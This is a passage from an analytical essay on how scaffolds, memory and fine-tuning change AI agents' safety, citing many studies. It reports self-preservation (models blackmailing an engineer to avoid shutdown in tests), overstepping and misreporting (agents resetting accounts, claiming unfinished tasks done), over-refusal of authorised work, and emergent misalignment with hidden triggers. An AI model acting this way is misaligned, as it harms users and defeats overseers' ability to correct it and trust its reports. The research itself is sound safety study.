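Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually didn't pass the answer options to the workers. Gringras recorded the prompts and found options in 75 of the 150 sent to the run that splits the task, but in only 8 of the 423 sent to workers. Without the options, the workers answered the items as open questions. The final run, which did receive the options, then had to turn those answers into a choice.

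Question format can make a considerable difference by itself. In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models both with and without answer options:

| Subject of the questions | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
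| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A model given no answer options has to write its own answer and cannot simply pick the one a user seems to want. On general knowledge questions, however, options help, probably because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Scoring may account for part of each difference, since a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another language model judged the open ones. Whatever the cause, a safety score can move by 5 to 20 points without any change to the model or its scaffold.

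Map-reduce turns multiple-choice questions into open ones, but this does not fully explain why it lowers scores. In an earlier blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". However, models did better on the bias and misconception questions when the options were removed, and map-reduce made them do worse on both. The format experiment also gave every worker the whole question, so it did not reproduce what map-reduce does.

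Gringras tested this more directly by adding the options back to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe without a scaffold, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Opus to 40% for GPT-5.2 and nothing for Llama 4. The missing options probably explain much of the drop, but the note may also have helped, so their exact share is unknown.

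This is partly a fault in the measurement, because few real tasks come with lettered answers. But the scaffold also left out information that the workers needed, and the same could happen when the assistant handles an invoice. If a worker has to decide whether a payment is allowed and its prompt omits the £5,000 limit, the assistant may exceed the limit, which would be a real change in its behaviour.

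### One model fell and another rose

In the sycophancy questions, a user describes themselves and their opinions, then asks for the model's view. The table gives the share of each model's answers that did not agree with the user. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because the provider answered requests for it with a different model.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
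| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

Map-reduce made sycophancy seriously worse in Opus and better in Llama 4, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it had no effect. This is probably the study's most important result for anyone who changes a scaffold, because a general finding about a scaffold may not even predict the direction of its effect on a particular model.

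Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for their workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of the cases, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Opus resisted the user in 18.7% of cases when it mentioned them and 46.0% when it did not, the latter being close to its score without a scaffold. For Llama 4, the rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. Perhaps Llama 4 became less sycophantic because it often didn't tell its workers the user's views. This is only a correlation, though. The questions in which a model mentioned those views may have differed in other ways, and the final run's input included the views in any case.

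If this explanation is right, Llama 4's inclination to flatter did not change, just as a flatterer's would not if he were writing to a stranger. Defenders of the equipment view could say that the agent is the same and has only lost an opportunity to flatter. But users would still get franker answers, and on the whole-system view that is a fact about the agent.

### How a scaffold can matter when it explains 0.5% of the variance

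Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variation in results and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%, which makes scaffolds seem negligible.

One reason the share is so small is that every single result is either safe or unsafe. Results of that kind vary a great deal, whatever causes them. If a proportion p of the answers is safe, their variance is p(1 − p). Here p is about 0.74, so the variance is about 0.19. The averages for direct answers and the three scaffolds (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of only about 0.0009. A rough estimate of the scaffold's share is therefore

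0.0009 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.5%

This figure already includes the 7.3-point drop. A drop of that size can matter a great deal to a company that processes thousands of invoices and still account for very little of the variation between individual answers.

The other reason is that opposite effects cancel out. The 0.5% measures a scaffold's average effect across every model and benchmark. If a scaffold lowered one model's score by 17 points and raised another's by 17, its average effect would be zero and it would explain none of the variance by this measure. Gringras accounts for such differences separately, and they are sometimes very large. DeepSeek's score on the misconception questions fell 37.8 points with map-reduce. The benchmark's share is large mostly because some benchmarks are much harder than others.

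### How far the results apply

Gringras tested simple versions of the scaffolds. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a notepad and a way to search its own prompt, and it called a tool in about a quarter of its runs. Its near-zero effect is therefore weak evidence about agents with a browser or a payment service. In the simulated bank experiment described earlier, models with a tool for moving money often broke rules they had followed in conversation.

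Gringras's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, but not deception or help with weapons. The models date from February 2026. Each scaffold also came with its own instructions, so the study cannot separate the effect of dividing up a task from that of the instructions to divide it. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6.

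### What skills and instructions add

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some techniques applied after training, including scaffolds, improved performance as much as training with 10 to 100 times more compute would have, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. One scaffold, LATS, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

A more recent test found a much larger gain. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 44 office tasks in imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. The agents ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from any company. The researchers then added "skills", which are files the agent opens when it needs to know how to operate a service, and a page of instructions with five rules about safety and five about working thoroughly.

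The table compares agents that have both additions with agents that have neither. Success is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Unsafe actions are the share of runs on safety tasks in which the agent did something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider.

| Model | Success without | Success with | Unsafe actions without | Unsafe actions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
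| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% |

Opus's gain between the second and third columns came from information about the services, not from learning office work. Li and colleagues call the low starting scores an "information floor, not a capability floor". Without the skills, agents did not know the commands for the services and often invented them. Between 39% and 65% of the runs ended within three steps. GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the tasks without skills when it ran in Codex, whose built-in tool definitions gave it some of the missing information.

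One could object that working out how to operate an unfamiliar service is itself an ability, and that the agents lacked it. That depends on whether we mean the configuration or the weights. The bare configuration tried and failed, so by the definition given earlier it lacked this capability. The same weights had it with a few more pages of text. Similarly, a new clerk can't file an invoice until someone shows her the accounting software, but we wouldn't call her incompetent. The claim that "the model can't do this" may therefore be true only of the configuration tested.

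The rates of unsafe actions also need careful interpretation, because the near-perfect safety scores in the fourth column belong to agents that could hardly do anything. An agent that can't work out how to send a document can't leak one that way. A company that had tested only the bare version might have mistaken this inability for good judgement. The safety tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so unsafe actions may be less frequent in ordinary work. The researchers also refined the skills and rules on the same tasks, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

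The safety rules did not always help. In Google's harness, Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of the safety runs with the skills alone and 33% with the rules added. In OpenClaw, the rate rose from 18% to 23% when the rules were added. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a legal notice that forbade it to amend some contracts before the clients had been told. The rules warned against obeying instructions hidden in documents, and Sonnet treated the notice as one of these and amended all five contracts.

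### Scaffolds that make little difference

These gains depend heavily on how poor the starting point was. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. METR normally uses fairly simple scaffolds, and some readers suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5 in Codex.

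Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to test their stability, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result.

Both products are built for people who check in on the work, and METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's versions of the two products were also slightly rough, and both models are now old. Still, the contrast with the office tasks makes sense, because METR's ordinary scaffolds already gave the models what they needed to work and a more elaborate one could add little.

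Other results fall between these extremes. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on a benchmark of general research tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with a scaffold that used a planner, a worker and a reviewer, but 56% with the ReAct scaffold. This 28-point difference excludes runs interrupted by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those count as failures. ReAct also had different tools, including another way of using the web, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

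Starace's other comparison is cleaner, because both scaffolds had the same tools. One used the three-role design, and in the other the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold and 75% with the three roles. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 23% on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, far below its results with the other two scaffolds. As in Gringras's study, whether a scaffold helped depended on the model.

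A scaffold can also change how much text or money an agent uses to get a result while hardly changing the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, with the same model, the share of programming tasks solved differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but some harnesses used up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which appeared with both models tested. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a scaffold built for a particular benchmark could make it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy.

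Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. This does not necessarily contradict Gringras's 0.5%, because the two studies analysed different kinds of variation. Gringras measured safety, while Gundlach and colleagues measured ability. They also analysed scores on whole benchmarks, where the randomness of individual answers has largely averaged out, after allowing for price and for differences between benchmarks.

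### A module that changes the agent's decisions

Scaffolds can also affect which action an agent chooses when it is able to take either. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTBOUNDARY* with closely matched tasks, some of which looked risky but were authorised, while others looked routine but were forbidden. For the invoice assistant, the first kind might be a large payment to a new account that the finance director has already approved, and the second might be an ordinary-looking payment to a supplier that the company has barred.

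GPT-5.5 avoided harm in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Yang and colleagues then added a module between the model's reasoning and its actions.

1. GPT-5.5 writes down what it intends to do next.
2. A second, much smaller model reads this along with the task and the history so far, and rewrites it if the intention seems too cautious or too reckless.
3. GPT-5.5 receives the rewritten version and chooses its action from there.

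With the module in place, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorised tasks, twice as many as before, and was just as safe on the forbidden ones. Its weights, tools and instructions were unchanged, so many of its earlier failures must have come from its choices. Across ten combinations of model and harness, the module raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden tasks by an average of 5.4.

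Training the second model made a large difference. An untrained version also raised GPT-5.5's completion of authorised tasks, to 46.7%, but its safety on the forbidden ones fell to 87.6%. Even the trained version lowered GPT-5.5's safety score over all the tasks, including openly harmful ones, from 99.4% to 95.5%. Language models simulated the tools and scored the runs, so the exact figures may not hold for real accounts.

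An ordinary harness had a smaller effect of the same kind. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, and was almost equally safe on the forbidden ones in both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw's instructions, which push the model to keep using its tools until the task is complete. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect with GPT-5.4, which refused 39 runs in OpenClaw after reading a warning that authentication was disabled, but carried on in Codex after reading the same warning.

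A defender of the equipment view can accept all of this, because GPT-5.5 still responds to each text exactly as it did before and the module only changes the text. But the module has its own weights, so on that view it must be a second agent, and the two agents now work in turn to produce the product's decisions. On the whole-system view, there is one agent, and the upgrade has made it less cautious. Both views fit the results, and on either one, testing GPT-5.5 alone would be a poor way to predict which payments the product will make.

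## What memory and fine-tuning change

Memory and fine-tuning can change an agent without an obvious upgrade, whereas the company knows which day it installed the payment tool. Once the invoice assistant saves notes, each day's work alters it slightly, and if the company retrains the model every night on new records, the weights change too. A year later, the assistant may behave quite differently from the one described in the test report, although nobody decided that it should.

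In terms of the function p_w(y | x) used earlier for a model's disposition, memory changes the prompt x. If the scaffold adds the notes m_t to the instructions s and the day's request q, the assistant's behaviour on day t depends on

p_w(y | s, m_t, q)

After the task, the scaffold saves another note, which turns m_t into m_t+1. The weights stay as they were.

Fine-tuning changes w. Engineers collect prompts together with the replies they want, and for each pair a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the wanted reply y* more probable:

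w_new = w − η∇L(w), where L(w) = −log p_w(y* | x)

Here η is the step size. The training examples don't appear in later prompts, so reading those prompts won't show what the model learned from them. Because the same weights process every prompt, training on invoices can affect the model's answer to a question about medicine.

### Experience that weakens refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that memory alone can make an agent less safe. It separately tests what happens when an agent that improves itself as it works changes its model, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of its steps). For the memory test, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model. The agent spent three rounds fixing faults in real software and wrote down strategies it could reuse. The researchers then asked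 it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and succeeded on 20.6%. It presumably tried and failed on the remaining quarter, so the success rate alone would understate the change.

Nobody had attacked the agent or given it anything harmful to remember. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents lean too heavily on past experience. Several paragraphs of coding advice might also make any request look like another coding job. The experiment compares a prompt with the strategies to one without them, so it can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of adding so much text about code.

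An agent can also draw a bad rule from its memory. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they received, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and a breathing exercise. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the histories, but with them the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, this figure measures how strongly a model follows its memory and is little evidence of how often ordinary work would produce such memories.

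The researchers also let a memory build up by itself. A simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds they gave it ten test questions. Its safety was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. A company that checked the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between those rounds, according to the logs, the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten questions make a small test, but the case is worrying because the cause was so ordinary.

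The workflow can drift in a similar way. Shao and colleagues had a program search for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. In the winning arrangement, the model wrote three answers and a further step combined them. Although this looked harmless, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the last step favoured the most detailed answer. Detailed answers to harmful requests are usually more harmful than vague ones.

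### Agents that can edit their own instructions

In the coding experiment, the agent's notes were separate from its instructions. However, OpenClaw, the harness used in the office tests described earlier, keeps an agent's personality, operating rules and long-term memory in text files, all of which the agent may edit. An agent can therefore rewrite the rules its owner gave it, and the new version will be in its next prompt.

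*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a test of six such agents in February 2026. Four used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

Ash was an agent belonging to a researcher called Chris. His colleague Natalie asked Ash to keep a secret and gave it a made-up password. When Ash let slip that a secret existed, she told it to delete the email, but it had no tool for that. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash mentioned that it could reset the whole account. After she had approved this twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its own mail. It also failed to check properly that the secret was gone. Other agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to each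 other, and several reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

Shapira and colleagues present case studies and do not estimate how often such failures occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. The cases cannot isolate the effect of memory, because Ash's missing tool and its willingness to obey a stranger also contributed. They do illustrate how hard it becomes to say what the tested agent was. An update to OpenClaw in the middle of the study repaired the agents' scheduled tasks, and everyone kept calling Ash by the same name. The researchers use "values" for everything that shapes an agent's conduct in advance, whether it comes from the developer's training or the owner's files, whereas the equipment view places an agent's values entirely in the weights.

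### Tests of lasting identity

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether an agent stays "itself," continuing work that Perrier and Bennett began. Neither is mainly a test of safety, so they may miss this kind of change.

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, each agent starts with a document that sets out its name, origins, mission, values, habits and the rules for changing any of these. The benchmark separately measures how well the agent recalls a fact from the document, combines several facts into a description of itself, and acts on the stated values in a new situation. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each took 32 tests for each of 16 invented identities, producing 1,536 answers.

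When asked directly for their "parent", the earlier identity from which they descend, the agents gave the right name in all 48 answers. When asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from, they gave it in one of 48. They had not lost the information. In a follow-up with eight identities, naming the wanted details in the request raised the number of self-descriptions with all three key names from none to seven. The result also depends on the grader, since Claude scored the same set of answers 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra did.

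The benchmark includes some safety tests, in which the agent should refuse to deceive or coerce someone or invade their privacy. Scores on these tests are reported separately and don't count toward the main score, so an agent could fail them all and still do well overall. The benchmark also compares freshly started agents and doesn't follow any one agent through an upgrade.

Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied a single agent, Ada, whose character comes from a document that the scaffold adds to every session. Tanner asked Ada the same few questions many times and measured how far apart the answers to different questions were:

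d(i, j) = √JSD(D_i, D_j)

D_i is the distribution of answers to question i. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two distributions are the same and ln 2 if they don't overlap. If a long session made Ada more generic, these distances should shrink. They did shrink when Tanner filled the prompt with extra text, and after 155,000 tokens Ada's answers to a challenge about its identity began with "This" instead of "I". However, the extra text was a single bureaucratic passage, repeated. With varied text, Tanner found no measurable shrinkage up to 150,000 tokens, and nobody has yet repeated the first-word test with such text.

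This usefully corrects the idea that agents inevitably lose their character in long sessions. But Tanner's three main questions are about identity, voice and metaphysics, and how an answer opens doesn't show how Ada would handle a payment. The customer-service agent would probably have passed both benchmarks at round 60, because it still remembered everything about who it was and had only learned to hand out refunds.

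### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known example of fine-tuning with unexpected effects is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on coding tasks in which the assistant supplies code with security holes that the user didn't ask for and isn't told about. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

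The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Two control groups make the experiment more convincing. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also showed no broad misalignment on the original tests if the requests in the training data gave a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The assistant's replies were identical in the two insecure datasets, so the difference must come from what the requests implied about the assistant's motives.

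Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They asked each model to finish 240 sentences and had another model score the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any fine-tuning can lower the score a little, they compared two fine-tuned versions of each model:

Δ = mean score after secure code − mean score after insecure code

When one sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after insecure code.

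The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four large models it covers, including the newer Qwen3.5. Large models therefore seem more susceptible, although few have been tested.

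DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding habit by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. The broad misalignment came later. Across all the runs that went wrong, stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the new skill. That is encouraging for a company that wants to fine-tune, but to stop in time it has to test the model repeatedly during training and know what kind of misbehaviour to test for.

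### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Most explanations involve personas, the characters that a model can adopt because it learned to imitate many kinds of writers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model trained to write treacherous code becomes more like a character who would write it, which also changes the opinions it expresses on other subjects.

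The evidence for this has grown stronger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data involved the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity, and that these directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing activity along them throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

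In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such patterns in a million web documents of the kind used to train language models. They found that the patterns matched stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps training an assistant on stories about villains has little effect, and it must be trained to answer like a villain to become misaligned.

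*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat language models like people. It proposes studying emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, by measuring how the training data relate to what the original model already represents. The two approaches may be closer than they seem, since a model could generalise from insecure code through the patterns that others call personas. Any account based on data also has to explain why adding or removing those patterns has such large effects. But the objection is partly fair, because a direction in a network can make villainous text more likely without being a character in any richer sense.

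The experiments with untouched models support Beckmann and Butlin's claim that the weights contain such malice before any narrow training. They also make the earlier puzzle about steering and fine-tuning a practical one, because researchers can now produce much the same misbehaviour with either method.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Training on the company's invoices may also weaken the agent's alignment, even though invoices, unlike insecure code, are harmless material. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment after training on secure code, and they cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that benign fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in ordinary dense models.

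Shao and colleagues found the same problem in models that train themselves. In one method, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. After training on self-generated data, every model they tested had lower safety scores, even when the data contained nothing harmful. The scores kept falling gradually over 200 training steps. After a similar process, a computer-using agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. For one model, brief safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

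Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and there is less evidence for today's strongest models. The loss likely happens because refusing harmful requests is a habit stored in the weights like any other, and training that rewards only success at a task does nothing to maintain it.

### Repairs that leave a trigger

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on small amounts of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, can reverse emergent misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several methods of training it away hide some of the misalignment.

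In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained something poisonous, and the rest were normal. The model then answered ordinary questions well. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They did the same with insecure code, where the trigger was an instruction to write the answer inside a line of Python. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with and without a reminder of the training data.

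| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good conduct | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

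The third row is fairly good news, because the later training removed nearly all the misbehaviour even when the trigger was present. Diluting the bad data was much less effective. The last row shows an effect in the original control group, which had seemed unharmed, though in GPT-4o it was tiny, at 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation, a method in which the training prompt gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. This often prevented the behaviour in ordinary use. But the behaviour sometimes returned when a later instruction resembled the one used in training, even if the later instruction meant the opposite.

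Suppose the company's records include a few hundred invoices that a corrupt manager approved. A model fine-tuned on all the records might pass every general safety test and misbehave only when its prompt resembles one of the company's invoices, as its prompts at work always do. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chats but badly in agentic tasks.

Cleaning the records first may not be enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, even though its training data contained only lists of numbers.

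### Good conduct that carried over

Training can also spread good behaviour further than one would expect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, an agent with access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In other tests, it could sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

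Anthropic's researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they replaced the replies with ones in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of the same kind of training data lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. These examples worked as well as the larger set of scenarios while using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader automated audit. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the replies. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should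 act and why), the rate was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also helped, although the model never needed the tools in those chats.

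Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on older models and cannot rule out failures that their tests miss. Training directly on the test scenarios lowered the test score but did little to improve behavior elsewhere. They consider such training risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to find.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a post about research priorities, while Kutasov and colleagues report particular experiments, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues had to try several kinds of training before they found one that carried over well, and their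 first attempt failed in the way Lindsey describes.

A third group at Anthropic had AI agents invent training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a well-behaved model would stay that way if a company fine-tuned it every night.

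### Memory and fine-tuning compared

Researchers have measured memory and fine-tuning with different tests, so it is hard to say which has the larger effect. Memory cut one agent's refusals by 45 percentage points, a larger figure than most of those for emergent misalignment, but that test covered only requests for harmful code. Fine-tuning's effects can spread more widely, though this difference is one of degree. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Afonin and colleagues in which harmful examples in the prompt, without any training, caused broad misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers. Examples of bad medical and security advice had this effect, but examples of insecure code did not. A memory full of bad advice might therefore have some of the same effects as fine-tuning.

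Either change is easy to undo completely. If the company deletes the notes, the model responds to each prompt as it did before, and if it has kept the old weights, it can reinstall them. The difficulty is to keep what the assistant has learned about suppliers and lose only the bad habit. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovers a little over a quarter of the loss:

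(66.9 − 54.4) ÷ (99.4 − 54.4) ≈ 0.28

If an agent's bad habit comes from a note in its memory, someone can look for the note and delete it. A fine-tuned model has no separate entry for the habit, so the usual remedy is more training, which may leave a trigger that still produces the habit.

Memory is easier to inspect for the same reason. In the customer-service case, the researchers could read the logs and find the refund that started the trouble. But a reviewer who read an agent's strategies for fixing software would have little reason to suspect that they might weaken refusals. With fine-tuning, a reader may learn nothing from either the weights or the training data, and a standard test can miss behaviour that needs a trigger. Looking inside the network is more promising, since the toxic-persona pattern sometimes predicted misalignment before the model's answers showed it. Lindsey expects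 such methods to become more necessary, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

Emergent misalignment supports the equipment view's premise that broad habits are in the weights. But an agent's conduct doesn't follow the weights closely enough to make them a good guide to who the agent is. If the weights determined which agent it was, the coding agent would have stayed the same agent even as its refusals fell by almost half. DeepSeek-V3.1 would already have been a different agent at step 8, when it had new weights and a new coding habit but otherwise gave normal answers. Even the name used for an AI can affect its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. After training on the constitution,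 models still gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

A defender can again reply that p_w covers every prompt, but the usual method of fine-tuning makes that reply awkward. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose scaled product the software adds to it:

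W′ = W + cBA

An engineer can store A and B in a separate file, load it for the accounts department and leave it out for everyone else. Loading the file changes what the network computes, so on the equipment view it produces a new agent. But the company can attach and remove the file as easily as the folder of notes, so in daily use it is like any other piece of equipment.

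## When AI developers assess a changed system again

Nobody can repeat every safety test each time an agent saves a note or an engineer loads a small file of new weights. Companies that train the most capable models therefore have re-evaluation triggers, which are rules for when a change requires a new assessment. To write such a rule, a company has to decide what it is assessing (a model, a product or an agent), which changes count, and who judges unclear cases.

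Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An invoice assistant that sends £4,000 to the wrong firm does far less harm than that, so adding a payment tool to it would probably not trigger either company's rules. But both companies have had to deal with the same problem as the invoice company, with much more at stake.

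### Anthropic's rule in 2025

Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company compared each model with the last one to have had a full assessment. Any of three things was enough for a new one:

- The model's results on automated tests in dangerous subjects had improved as much as they would with four times the "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
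- The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, thought it was warranted.

Effective compute measures all progress in training as if it came from more computing power. If a developer doubles the computing power and makes its training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

In a footnote, Anthropic counted better prompting and agent scaffolding among the improvements that accumulate toward a new assessment under its six-month rule. It measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. An existing model could therefore need a new assessment even if its weights had not changed.

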